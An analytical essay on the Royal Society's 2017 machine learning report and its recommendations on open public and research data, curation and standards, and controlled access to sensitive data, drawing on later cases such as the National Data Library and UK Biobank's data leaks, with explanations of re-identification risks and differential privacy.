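# The Royal Society's 2017 machine learning report: its recommendations on data access and stewardship

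## The report, its authors and why it began with data

The Royal Society published *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example* in April 2017. A working group of fourteen people, led by the statistician Peter Donnelly, wrote the policy report on how the United Kingdom should prepare for a technology that was already used in spam filters, voice assistants and online recommendations. Its recommendations range from school lessons to immigration policy, but they start with who should be able to use data, in what form and under what rules.

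The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the UK's national academy of science and a self-governing fellowship of scientists. It advises government but has no power over it, so its recommendations take effect only if a minister, a research funder or a journal chooses to act on them.

### From a conference to a report

The Society's interest in machine learning and data goes back to a conference it held on 22 May 2015. Hermann Hauser, a venture capitalist, organised it with Robert Ghanea-Hercock of the telecoms company BT. Their foreword to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* conference report attributed the recent surge in applications to the combination of large datasets and cheap, powerful hardware, and described an urgent need to extract value from the data accumulating in the life sciences. Malcolm Grant, who then chaired NHS England, believed that the health service's 55 million patient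 records, together with British expertise in life science, could make the country a world leader in medical machine learning. Simon Thompson of BT was less optimistic, pointing out that older companies keep their data in thousands of linked databases, that getting it out is expensive, and that somebody then has to deal with noise, missing values and orphaned records before any analysis can start.

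In the summer of 2015 a small core group under Ottoline Leyser drew up terms of reference, which the Society's Council, its governing body, approved that September. The four aims in the Royal Society's *Project scope* were to raise awareness of machine learning, improve public debate, identify the technical and social problems, and work out how the UK could benefit. None of them mentions access to data. The core group also excluded some subjects, including robotics, employment and automated decisions inside government, because other bodies were studying them.

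The Royal Society (2015) opened the project on 20 November 2015 with a call for evidence and a horizon of five to ten years. Five months later, Donnelly (2016) sent the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee a sample of the working group's questions, which concerned ethical and legal challenges, the supply of skills, and the barriers that kept some industries from using the technology. The list still did not name data access, although the letter mentioned the "potentially vast pool of data from patients" that might help doctors choose better treatments. In the published report, the working group named three areas for action, put the data environment first, and presented all three as findings from its evidence. The emphasis on data therefore seems to have come more from the work, and from what people like Grant and Thompson had been saying since the conference, than from the brief.

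That evidence came from written submissions, expert workshops, meetings with senior people in six industries, and a public dialogue that the polling company Ipsos MORI ran for the Society. The machine learning report also counts 60,000 "digital interactions", which are online viewings of events and uses of an infographic, and 15,000 face-to-face encounters, which are attendances at public events. These two figures measure publicity, and only the roughly 1,500 participants in the dialogue and workshops and some 500 practitioners could have influenced the content. Only 9% of the members of the public surveyed recognised the term "machine learning", though 89% had heard of at least one thing it does.

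Four outside reviewers then read the draft: Mike Lynch, a technology investor; Genevra Richardson, a professor of law; Chris Williams, a professor of machine learning; and Tom Simpson, a philosopher of public policy. The Society asked them to referee the technical content and presentation, not to endorse the conclusions. Council gave the final approval. The Society called the panel independent. The reviewers were independent of the working group, but Simpson had sat on the core group that wrote the project's terms of reference.

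### Learning from examples

A spam filter shows what the working group meant by machine learning. In older programming, a person writes the filter's rules by hand, such as blocking any message that contains a certain phrase. These rules fail as soon as spammers change their wording. With machine learning, a person instead collects a sample of emails and labels each one as spam or not spam. The system learns from the sample which words, senders and other features go with each label, and uses those patterns to sort new mail. When a user moves a wrongly sorted message back to the inbox, that correction refines the patterns.

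The labelled emails are the training data, the examples from which the system learns. The report's glossary limits the term to labelled examples, but its main text uses it for any examples an algorithm learns from, which is the more useful sense. How well the filter works depends on its sample. If every email in it is in English, the filter has very little basis for classifying a message in Welsh. The working group makes the general point in its glossary, under "bias": skewed training data leads to skewed algorithms.

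The group based all its data proposals on the premise that machine learning is "a method that requires data and a tool that enables uses of it". Developers need data to build and train a system, which they can then use to find patterns in more data than any human could read through.

In one image-labelling contest, the accuracy of the best systems rose from 72% in 2010 to 96% in 2015, which is better than people manage. The working group attributed the success in image and speech recognition "in no small part" to the explosion of training data. But algorithms and processors had also improved over those years. Donnelly gave all three causes at the launch, according to UKAuthority, a news service for the public sector, and the working group didn't try to divide the credit between them. The contest results are good evidence that data was necessary, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of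 data was what held the UK back in 2017. The report also contains signs of other shortages. The drug company GSK, for example, said that a quarter of its data science vacancies had stayed empty for eighteen months.

The group limited its claim to "many (but not all)" applications, and one exception is that developers can sometimes generate the examples themselves. To build AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, DeepMind started with 30 million moves from games that amateurs had played online. From these, the program learned to predict a human player's next move 57% of the time. It then played against itself and trained on millions of those games. This works for Go because the rules describe the game completely, so a computer can simulate it exactly. Nobody has a simulator of that quality for a cancer patient or a benefits claimant, and the group warned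 that a simulation that leaves out something important will give misleading results. The group's claim is therefore strongest where the examples have to come from real people's lives, above all in medicine and public services, which are also where access to data is hardest to arrange.

The group supported the second half of the premise, that machine learning gets value out of data, partly by pointing to the amount of data available. It repeated estimates that 90% of the world's data was less than five years old and that the total grew by 2.5 billion gigabytes a day. Volume is a poor guide to value, though, since much of this data is uploaded videos and location signals from phones. Genetics, the field Donnelly came from, is a better example.

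### Peter Donnelly and large-scale genetics

Donnelly was Professor of Statistical Science at Oxford and had directed the university's Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics since 2007. (Gene Forum's *Sir Peter Donnelly* dates the end of that post to 2017, while the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Peter Donnelly* dates it to 2018.) Before the machine learning project, he was best known for leading the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which looked for the genetic basis of common diseases.

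The Consortium used genome-wide association studies, in which researchers read each participant's DNA at a very large number of positions and compare how often each variant occurs in people with a disease and in controls. Most variants change the risk only slightly, so the difference can't be distinguished from chance unless the study is very big, which is why no single laboratory could do it. *Identifying disease associations via genome-wide association studies*, a later analysis of the Consortium's data, reports that the project involved more than 50 British research groups, about 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases, and about 3,000 controls. All seven comparisons used the same controls; if each disease team had recruited 3,000 of its own, the Consortium would have needed 21,000. Pooling and reusing data made the study affordable, and the later analysis is an example of other scientists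 learning more from the same records.

Donnelly also led a successor project, which covered more than 20 conditions and over 60,000 people. He then led the work of reading the genetic variants of participants in UK Biobank, a national health research resource. The working group later presented both UK Biobank and the Consortium as models for giving researchers access to sensitive data.

Donnelly also had a commercial stake in the field. In 2014 Donnelly and three colleagues founded Genomics plc, a company that analyses genetic and health data to find drug targets and predict disease, and became its chief executive in 2017. Genomics plc (2019) reported that its database linked variants at 14 million positions in human DNA to more than 10,000 measurements on people, and the company was using machine learning to search it. Its business depends directly on the kind of data access the working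 group recommended. Donnelly knew from experience how much shared data can yield and how to share it under safeguards, but also stood to benefit from wider access.

### The other members and their employers

Eleven of the fourteen members held university posts. They included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the lawyer Roger Brownsword, the statistician Sofia Olhede, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and several specialists in machine learning and robotics. Janet Thornton was a former director of the European Bioinformatics Institute. The machine learning report lists no affiliations with patient groups, consumer bodies or privacy organisations.

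Several members had posts at technology companies. Demis Hassabis was the founder and chief executive of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Yee Whye Teh, an Oxford professor, had also been a research scientist at DeepMind since August 2016. Neil Lawrence of Sheffield became a director of machine learning at Amazon in September 2016, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge became chief scientist at Uber in March 2017, a month before publication. Hassabis was the only member with a post at DeepMind, Amazon or Uber when the project began, but four members had one by the end. Hauser, the conference organiser, co-founded the investment firm Amadeus Capital Partners. He, Hassabis and Ghahramani had also belonged to the core group that set the terms of reference.

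Donnelly did not see this movement between universities and industry as a problem in itself. In IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?*, Donnelly said that technology companies could pay far more than universities, and that one answer was a world with "one foot in academia and one in industry". Three members of the group had taken up roughly that position during the project. Without such people, a machine learning panel in 2017 would have struggled to find equal expertise. Still, the overlap invites the objection that industry helped to shape proposals that would benefit it.

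As a safeguard, the Society required members to act as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and to declare any potential conflicts of interest. The rule did not bar members with conflicts from taking part. Readers got only some of the benefit of disclosure, because the published appendix lists members' posts but not their declarations. It gives the Uber and Amazon appointments with their dates, but for Donnelly it lists the two Oxford posts and omits Genomics plc.

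### Open, public, accessible and usable data

The working group needed some distinctions before it could recommend anything, because people tend to use "open" for any data they can get hold of. It took its definition from the Open Data Institute's *Open data roadmap for the UK* (2015), the work of a non-profit organisation that promotes the publication of data. Open data is data that someone has published under a licence which expressly lets anyone reuse, share and modify it. The licence is what counts. The Institute's example was Twitter: anyone could read the feeds at any time, but reusing the data meant buying a licence with strict conditions. The feeds were public, in the sense that anyone could see them, and they were not open. (Public *sector* data is something else again. A hospital's patient records belong to the public sector, and the public has no business reading them.)

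Data is accessible to anyone who can obtain it, even if it isn't open to everybody. UK Biobank's records are not open, for example, but researchers can use them under an access agreement. Accessible data is usable only if it is in good enough order to analyse and comes with enough information to show what it means. If a government department publishes a spreadsheet under the most permissive licence available, but the columns are mislabelled and half the entries are blank, a system that learns from it will learn the errors. Access and usability therefore need different remedies, such as licences for the first and data cleaning for the second.

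The group used "data governance" to mean the laws, ethical and professional norms, and working practices that govern how people collect, store, use and transfer data, together with the institutions that set and enforce them.

The working group made three kinds of proposal on data: opening up public and research data, giving controlled access to data too sensitive to publish, and building a new framework for data governance. It left the design of that framework to a separate project that the Society was running with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. The two academies had begun gathering views with their *Data Governance Call for Evidence* (2016), and they published their joint report in June 2017.

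## Making public and research data open and usable by machines

The British government already published a good deal of data in 2017. The Royal Society working group credited it for this and called for a "new wave of 'open data for machine learning'". The group wanted more datasets released under open licences. It also wanted computers to be able to process them without someone fixing the data first, which proved harder to achieve.

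### Public sector data

The economic case relied on figures from other sources. A 2013 market assessment by the consultants Deloitte for the business department put the direct value of public sector information to the UK economy at £1.8 billion. Stephan Shakespeare's government-commissioned review, from the same year, gave a larger figure of up to £6.8 billion, including wider social and economic benefits. The count of more than 40,000 open datasets on data.gov.uk, the government's data portal, came from the government's 2017 UK Digital Strategy.

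None of these figures measures what machine learning would add. The two sums cover all kinds of public information and all uses of it, and both were four years old. The number of datasets the portal listed is a poor guide to whether anyone could use them. The figures support the claim that public data was worth having, but they can't show that releasing more would be worth the cost.

The group was in effect asking ministers to honour a commitment the UK had already made. It pointed to a 2013 international open data charter, under which the UK had agreed to publish government data by default, in formats that allow automated processing.

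Open publication suits some data much better than others. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) advise against training on summarised data, because averaging removes the detail and variation that a system learns from. A government could safely publish a table of average hospital waits by region, but not the patient records behind it, which would make a much better training set. The recommendation is therefore most useful for data that isn't about people, such as live traffic readings, weather observations and the text of the law.

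### Strategic datasets and the large technology companies

The group qualified its recommendation, saying government should open its data "while recognising the value of strategic datasets". It was worried about what it called a "first mover feedback" advantage. It did not explain the mechanism, but a simple example shows how it works. A company uses a public dataset to train a better service. The service attracts users, whose clicks and corrections give the company new training data to improve it further. A rival that starts with the same dataset a year later lacks the data from those users. *AI's sight test*, Carolan's article for the Centre for Public Impact, describes the same advantage at Google and Amazon, whose lead grows as their systems gain users.

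If that is right, a government that gives away a unique dataset may hand a lasting advantage to whoever exploits it first. The group was thinking particularly of NHS data, and concluded that the state would increasingly need to manage its significant datasets strategically. It did not say who should decide which datasets count as strategic, or whether managing them meant charging for access, attaching conditions or withholding them. Without a clear test for what counts as strategic, a department that would rather not publish could apply the label to almost any dataset.

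On 25 April 2017 the technology news site TechCrunch objected that the proposals served large technology firms. The objection has considerable merit. Such firms have the engineers and computing power to exploit open data, and private data to combine it with. Several members of the working group also held posts at such companies. The group did recognise the problem, writing in its passage on strategic datasets that how the benefits of open data are distributed "is important", but it proposed no safeguard.

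Carolan reports a better answer from Jeni Tennison, as chief executive of the Open Data Institute. Tennison granted that opening data helps large firms more than small ones, but argued that when data stays closed or costs money, a large firm can pay for it, hire lawyers to negotiate the licence, or build a substitute. A small firm can't afford to experiment at all. Her example was the official file of UK addresses, which had a strict licence. Google made its own version, which was less reliable but kept improving as users sent corrections (disproportionately in wealthier areas). The licence hadn't kept Google out of the market, but it remained an obstacle for anyone without Google's resources.

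Tennison's argument works for data that a rich company can recreate. It is much weaker for data such as decades of national health records, which neither Google nor a start-up can rebuild. The group wanted an exception for such datasets, so the two replies are reasonably compatible. A policy could follow both by publishing data that large firms could replicate anyway and thinking harder about whether to publish the rest.

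Neither reply deals with the data that companies hold. The working group cited an estimate that better use of data could generate £66 billion of business and innovation opportunities in the UK. It noted that even competitors can gain from pooling summaries, for instance to benchmark themselves, and hoped that platforms or marketplaces would make sharing easier. But it saw little sense in companies sharing data that was sensitive or gave them a significant competitive advantage, and it made no recommendation on the subject. In its data proposals, it asked departments, charities, universities and journals to give things up or pay for things, but asked nothing of technology companies. This seems to me the best ground for TechCrunch's complaint. Carolan, by contrast, thought governments might need "good old fashioned hard regulation" to get large firms to share.

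### Research data

The group wanted data from publicly funded and charity-funded research to be "open by default", which means researchers would have to justify withholding it. It argued that other scientists could then check the original analysis and reuse the data to make further discoveries, and that in some cases companies could build products on it.

The group wanted journals and funders to enforce data sharing. It asked journals to insist, where appropriate, that researchers make their data available in its original form, or as summary statistics if it contains sensitive personal information. It asked funders to pay for the work. Preparing a dataset for other people to use takes skilled staff and a lot of time, and most of the benefit goes to those people. Yet the group found that the guidance for grant applicants did not make clear how much of this work they could claim for. It also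 asked funders to make sure that reviewers and grant panels appreciate data management. This is sensible, because an applicant who budgets for a data manager will otherwise just look more expensive than a rival who doesn't.

Researchers may also benefit from sharing their data. The group cited a 2007 study by Heather Piwowar and colleagues, who found that cancer papers with publicly available data received 69% more citations, independently of the journal, publication date and authors' country. This is only a correlation, and well-funded laboratories may be both more able to share data and more likely to produce work that others cite.

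The group took four tests for the data researchers release from *Science as an open enterprise*, a 2012 Society report. Data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Suppose a laboratory has measured the blood pressure of a thousand mice. If the readings sit on a server that nobody outside can find, they are not accessible. If the laboratory posts them online in a column headed "BP2_adj", with no explanation, they are accessible but not intelligible. An outsider who learns what the heading means, but not which instrument took the readings or how often it failed, still can't assess how far to trust them. If the laboratory publishes the data as a scanned printout, they are barely usable, because somebody has to type in a thousand numbers before any analysis can start.

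Six months after the machine learning report, the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) also called for publicly funded researchers to publish their underlying data in machine-readable formats with clear information about rights. In the social sciences, a permanent institution does much of the work that the group wanted funders to pay for. The UK Data Service's *Beyond 10,000* (2026) describes staff who work with researchers to improve documentation, enrich metadata and manage the conditions of access. The Economic and Social Research Council has funded this work for nearly 60 years, and few disciplines could build a similar service from individual grants.

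### Curation, metadata and standards

Some faults in a published dataset are less obvious than a blank entry or a mislabelled column. Suppose a hospital publishes three patients' waiting times, in days, as 10, 20 and 999, where 999 means the true figure is missing. Hospital staff would know to skip the 999, but a program that isn't written to exclude it will calculate an average wait of 343 days, when the average of the two real figures is 15.

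The licence, file format and arithmetic are all sound here. The damage would also be harder to spot on a larger scale. If one hospital in a region loses more of its records than the others, a system trained on the region's data will learn that the hospital's patients wait for years. A single line of metadata stating that 999 means "not recorded" would prevent this.

The group called the work of making data usable "curation". It includes reducing errors, attaching metadata, making clear where the data came from and what restrictions apply, and reconciling sources that don't match, as when one hospital counts waits in days and another in weeks. The group noted that curation can take a significant proportion of a data project's time. It also expected more kinds of people to use metadata. Data scientists need to know what a column means, but a company's compliance staff need to trace where the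 data has been, and people who have sold or contributed data may want to check that the recipient is using it in an approved way.

Standards are supposed to save everyone from solving these problems separately. If all hospitals mark a missing value in the same way, one program can read all their files. But in 2017 there were too many standards. The group counted thousands, each covering "a tiny fragment of the problem", and organisations that adopted different ones could not exchange data. It recommended new open standards designed for machine analysis and gave the government a key role in creating them. New standards risk adding to the surplus unless people drop their old ones, and the group said little about how ministers might bring that about.

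The group also considered whether developers could use artificial data instead of real data. Simulation is attractive in robotics because a robot can work out the consequences of thousands of movements without risking damage. Another method is to train a generative model, which learns the features of a real dataset and produces new records resembling it. Either method may leave out something important, so the group advised "considerable caution" about relying on them in real-world settings. The original data would also still need curation, because a model trained on the hospital's spreadsheet could produce records of patients who wait 999 days. The government's 2026 guidelines are somewhat more favourable. They allow synthetic data to supplement or replace real data, depending on the stage of a project, and the Department for Work and Pensions already uses it where access to the real records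 is restricted.

### The National Data Library

The nearest thing to the group's "new wave" is the National Data Library, which the government launched in June 2026. Wray, in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, reported the plan to turn data.gov.uk into a "single trusted gateway" to public sector data. (The UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) dates the launch to June 2025. That looks like a slip, since the government set up the group only in September 2025, to advise on the Library's design.)

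In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the Library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. The minister, Stephanie Peacock, gave neither figure in her reply, published in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). She said the team had added over 80 pages that gather data on common topics, and the portal listed over 46,000 other datasets. Most need no approval, and if one needs a licence, the Library sends the user to the publisher. The Library is, in effect, an improved catalogue of open data. The total had grown by perhaps 15% in the nine years since the working group cited a figure of more than 40,000 datasets.

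Even that comparison may make the portal look better than it was, because many of its entries had broken links. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report in *The National Data Library* that their team tested 250,260 links in June 2026 and found possible errors in 89,217. Councils and NHS trusts had merged and taken down their websites, commercial hosts had closed, and publishers had moved files without updating the links. According to Lanman and Panayotova, the links had decayed while teams concentrated on other services. The team has since removed more than 60,000 broken links and repaired others, reducing the share of dead links from over 30% to about 7%. This valuable work also exposes a gap in the 2017 proposals, because the group recommended that research funders pay for looking after data but made no matching recommendation for government departments.

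Data that is online may still not reach the systems people now use to look things up. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found that Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages on which many AI developers train their models, had collected 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk by April 2024. Yet when researchers put 195 test questions to AI models, the models correctly referred to the portal's statistics in only five cases. Ordinary government web pages matter more than the portal's tables, which left almost no trace in the models. The Open Source Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI* summarises an experiment in which language models made more false statements after researchers removed the contribution of government websites.

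Those tests measured what models remembered from training, which matters less if a model can consult the source when answering a question. The government is testing this approach with legal records. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (January 2026) announced five trial projects, including one to convert Met Office weather data into formats suitable for AI and one on the National Archives' legal records. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports early evidence from the legal project that connecting AI systems to the records through a common protocol makes their answers significantly better. It also judges the Archives' data to be nearly ready for AI, and attributes much of that readiness to skilled staff and strong leadership.

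Most departments are not in that position. Interviews for the January 2026 guidelines revealed inconsistent data structures at the Department for Work and Pensions and "minimal or missing" metadata in education tables. The guidelines say that an open dataset isn't necessarily ready for AI, a conclusion the ODI also reached after examining ten open datasets. They tell publishers to document what each field means, where the data came from and what is wrong with it, much as the working group had asked. But the guidelines are only advice, and the officials who wrote them reported that the people responsible for datasets often lack the authority to enforce standards or secure investment.

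The June launch also came with a project on young children. Separate public services often hold information about the same child in separate systems, and the project is still exploring how to connect those systems (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026, *Connecting data to enable modern digital government*). The records could not be published openly because they are about identifiable children.

### A metadata standard from outside government

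The standard the working group wanted now exists, at least for machine learning datasets, but the government didn't create it. *Croissant* (Benjelloun and Mattson, 2024) introduced a metadata format that people from industry and universities developed through MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. The format describes a dataset's contents, how its files are organised, and facts relevant to responsible use, all in a structure that software can read. In version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, publishers can also record a dataset's full history and state its licence and consent conditions in a form that software can enforce. This covers the needs of the compliance staff and data owners the group had in mind.

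Croissant has avoided becoming another little-used standard because an influential conference required it. *Croissant Baker* (2026) notes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires Croissant metadata with every submission to its dataset tracks. CKAN, a software project for running data portals, has released a plugin that lets portals publish their listings in the format. The group was right that standards spread when somebody influential promotes them, though it had looked mainly to the government to do this.

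Writing the metadata is still slow. *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites a survey in which 16% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS dataset track had trouble submitting, mainly with hosting their data and generating the metadata. By then, people were adding more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, far more than anyone could describe by hand. The usual way to generate a Croissant file also starts with uploading the dataset to a public platform. Hospitals can't do that, and theirs is the kind of data that interested the working group most. The *Croissant Baker* team built a tool that runs on the data holder's own computers. Its output agreed 97–100% of the time with metadata from the data's producers or from existing standards, where the team could make that comparison.

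### The view from Cambridge

ai@cam's *Access to data for research*, written when the Library was still a proposal, draws lessons for it from six Cambridge projects. Two people who had worked on the 2017 report, Neil Lawrence and Jessica Montgomery, wrote the foreword with Gina Neff and Diane Coyle. Lawrence had been a member of the working group and was by then a professor at Cambridge, and Montgomery was director of the university's AI programme. The projects illustrate problems with data access in detail, but six projects at one rich university can't show how common those problems are.

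Mireia Crispin's group builds AI tools to predict how women with ovarian cancer will respond to treatment. Some of the older biopsies and scans it needs are in storage in Wales, and someone has to retrieve and scan them by hand. A data manager funded by Cancer Research UK then cleans the records and prepares them for research. The working group had recommended this arrangement, but Crispin struggles to find people for the job because they can earn far more in industry. Scott Hosking's team models the polar regions, in a field that has long published its data openly, and it too needs data managers and software engineers.

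Other projects needed data held by private companies, where the working group had left a gap. Amy Orben, who studies social media and young people's mental health, obtained platform data partly by having participants use their legal right to their own records. Vasco Carvalho analysed banking transactions through a collaboration with the Office for National Statistics. Both projects depended on an intermediary with the expertise and rules needed for the exchange.

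*Access to data for research* draws on cases like these to list what a national data infrastructure might include: a body that brokers access agreements, an archive of open research for AI systems to mine, and a secure environment that brings data, software and computing power together. Users of the Library that Peacock described in October 2026 have to arrange any licence with the publisher themselves. Crispin has to do the same on a larger scale, approaching hospitals one at a time, each with its own data systems and rules, and with "no guarantee that you're ever going to get the full data".

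## Giving controlled access to sensitive data

Removing the names from hospital records may not make them safe to publish. The working group warned that anonymisation is hard to guarantee once someone links datasets together, and it recommended controlled access instead.

### Why removing names is not enough

In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives. The agency had removed the names but left in each patient's date of birth, sex and postal code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the electoral roll for the city of Cambridge for $20. The state's governor, William Weld, was one of six people on it with his date of birth. Three of the six were men, and only Weld lived in his postal code, so Sweeney could identify his medical record.

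The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that the case was less clear-cut than it sounds. The roll listed only a little over half of the city's residents, so it might have missed another man with the same details. Newspapers had already reported Weld's stay in hospital, though an attacker could use those reports too.

Machine learning adds a different danger because it can reveal things that nobody recorded. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes. They condensed tens of thousands of Likes into 100 underlying patterns, fitted a statistical model to nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every tenth. Given a randomly chosen gay man and straight man,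 the model could tell which was which 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 85% for Democrats and Republicans, but only 60% for whether someone's parents had stayed together.

The figures overstate how well an employer or a government could identify gay men, because choosing between two people is easier than finding the few gay men in a whole population. Still, fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on weak hints. Deleting the obviously sensitive columns from a dataset would leave such hints in place.

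### Access by application

As an alternative, the group proposed giving data to specific users under "clear and binding legal constraints", with a statement of acceptable uses. Its main example was UK Biobank, which holds health records, physical measurements and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. A report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee describes the application process (UK Biobank, 2026).

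Suppose a university team wants to use UK Biobank data to test whether eye scans can predict heart disease. The university must show a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that meets international regulations and is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The team then describes its project, confirms that it is health-related and in the public interest, and says which tier of data it needs. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews applications, and the Access Committee refers some to ethics advisers or a panel of participants.

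If UK Biobank approves the project, the university signs a three-year contract whose terms it can't negotiate. It may use the data only for that project and may not sell it or pass it on. The team receives records without names, exact dates of birth or rare occupations, and brain scans with the faces blurred. It must report every year, publish its findings and return its results for others to use. UK Biobank compares the publications with the approved project. At the end, the university must delete any data it has downloaded.

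The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which Donnelly had led, used a similar but simpler system. A data access committee considered requests for individual genetic records, and successful applicants agreed to keep the records confidential and not to try to identify anyone.

The group thought these arrangements might suit the NHS, whose data had "huge potential" to improve treatment and the running of the service. It said little about how that would work, and asked government to consider the "form and function" of new models for sharing data. One weakness in the comparison is that UK Biobank's volunteers signed up for research, whereas someone who goes to hospital with a broken arm has asked only for treatment.

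### DeepMind and the Royal Free

An NHS case was already under investigation when the group published. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London had agreed to give DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sat on the working group, identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. (The app applied a fixed NHS formula and did not use machine learning.)

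In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The trust had not told patients enough about what it was doing or shown that testing an app required so many records. The Commissioner did not fine the trust, but made it commit to measures including a privacy assessment and an independent audit.

The Royal Free and DeepMind had a written agreement, so legal terms alone were not enough. They lacked the outside scrutiny that UK Biobank applicants face from people who have no stake in the project and can ask whether it needs all the data. In its recommendation, the group praised the UK Biobank model and mentioned the legal constraints and acceptable uses, but left out this scrutiny.

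### UK Biobank data on sale

UK Biobank has since had serious failures. In November 2023 *The Observer* reported that it had given insurance companies access to data. UK Biobank replied that the data was de-identified and that the companies had used it for health research. In March 2026 *The Guardian* reported that researchers had exposed participants' data online. UK Biobank said they did this unintentionally while publishing their code, as journals often require. It later suspended a major US university because one of the university's researchers had been careless.

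A month after the *Guardian* report, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff examined more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' de-identified records, and one of these described records on all 500,000. UK Biobank matched samples from the sellers against its own systems and traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank had no clear explanation for the third case, and could not independently verify what the hospitals said.

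The data got out through a gap in the controls. Since 2024, nearly all researchers had been required to work on UK Biobank's online platform, which stopped them from downloading the original files. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered the data and exported it as results.

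Safeguards were even weaker until 2024, when UK Biobank still sent de-identified data to researchers to analyse on their own computers. It used this system when the working group cited UK Biobank as a model. More than 4,000 projects received copies of the data. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies.

UK Biobank apologised, banned the institutions it held responsible and closed the platform to everyone. Alibaba removed the listings. The Oversight Committee believed that nobody had bought data through them, although UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one. By 22 May, only 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

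UK Biobank also said it knew of no case in 14 years in which anyone had re-identified a participant without that participant's help. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, since somebody who re-identified a participant would have little reason to report it. The committee found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the risk of re-identification and recommended new research. The committee's independence was limited, since all five members already sat on UK Biobank committees and its secretary was one of the executives it interviewed. But it hired an outside risk expert, who concluded that UK Biobank might never have noticed the listings without the tip-off.

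UK Biobank could use the contract to punish institutions after the event, but not to retrieve a copy of the data. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this case that data holders must keep overseeing what happens after they grant access, because vetting researchers beforehand is not enough. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the most important remedy was to prevent downloads of individual records, because the old system was "built on trust". The working group was right that sensitive data needs controlled access, but it relied too heavily on contracts.

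### What summary statistics can reveal

Where participants' consent did not allow researchers to share individual records, the group recommended releasing summary statistics. In genetics, these are typically the frequencies of each variant among people with a disease and among controls. The group said outsiders could use these statistics for most analyses "while protecting the privacy of individuals in the study". Nils Homer and colleagues had shown in 2008 that this protection could fail.

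Their method requires the target's own genetic data, perhaps from another database. At each position in the DNA, or marker, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which Homer and colleagues scored as Y = 0, 0.5 or 1. They compared this score with the variant's frequency in the general population, Pop, and in the study group, M:

|Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

A positive result means the person is closer to the study group than to the population. If Y is 0.5, Pop is 0.30 and M is 0.31, the result is 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01. Chance could easily produce this result, so it isn't evidence by itself. But each person in a study shifts the group's frequencies very slightly towards their own DNA. Over many markers these shifts add up, while random differences largely cancel out.

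Suppose a participant's results average 0.001 per marker, with a random spread of 0.05. Over 100 independent markers, they add up to about 0.1, which is too small to detect against a random spread of 0.5. Over 250,000 markers, the total is about 250 and the spread is only 25. Real markers are not fully independent, and larger studies dilute each person's effect, so the attack is often harder than this. If everyone in the study group has a particular disease, showing that someone is in the group reveals their diagnosis.

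The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, which had funded Donnelly's Consortium, responded by moving such data from public websites into controlled access. Ten years later, the NIH made most of its genomic summaries public again because it decided that the scientific benefit outweighed a small risk, but it kept controls for sensitive studies. UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress very small counts and to include at least 100 participants in each cell of their online genetic tables. Summary statistics are much safer than individual records, but the group should have said that they reduce the risk without removing it.

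### Differential privacy and homomorphic encryption

The group also hoped for technical solutions. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a published result about whether a particular person's data was included. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person. A method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

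A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a hospital wants to publish that 120 of its patients have diabetes, with ε = 0.5. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/0.5 = 2. The published figure will fall within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. If one of these patients were missing from the data, the true count would be 119, but any given published figure would be at most about 1.65 times as likely with one count as with the other. An outsider therefore learns very little about any one patient.

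The same noise would make a count of three patients with a rare disease useless. The protection also weakens with each release. Releasing ten such figures from the same records can bring the total ε to 5, raising the limit from 1.65 to about 148. Differential privacy does not prevent inferences like those from Facebook Likes, because a model trained on other people's data works just as well on someone who never took part.

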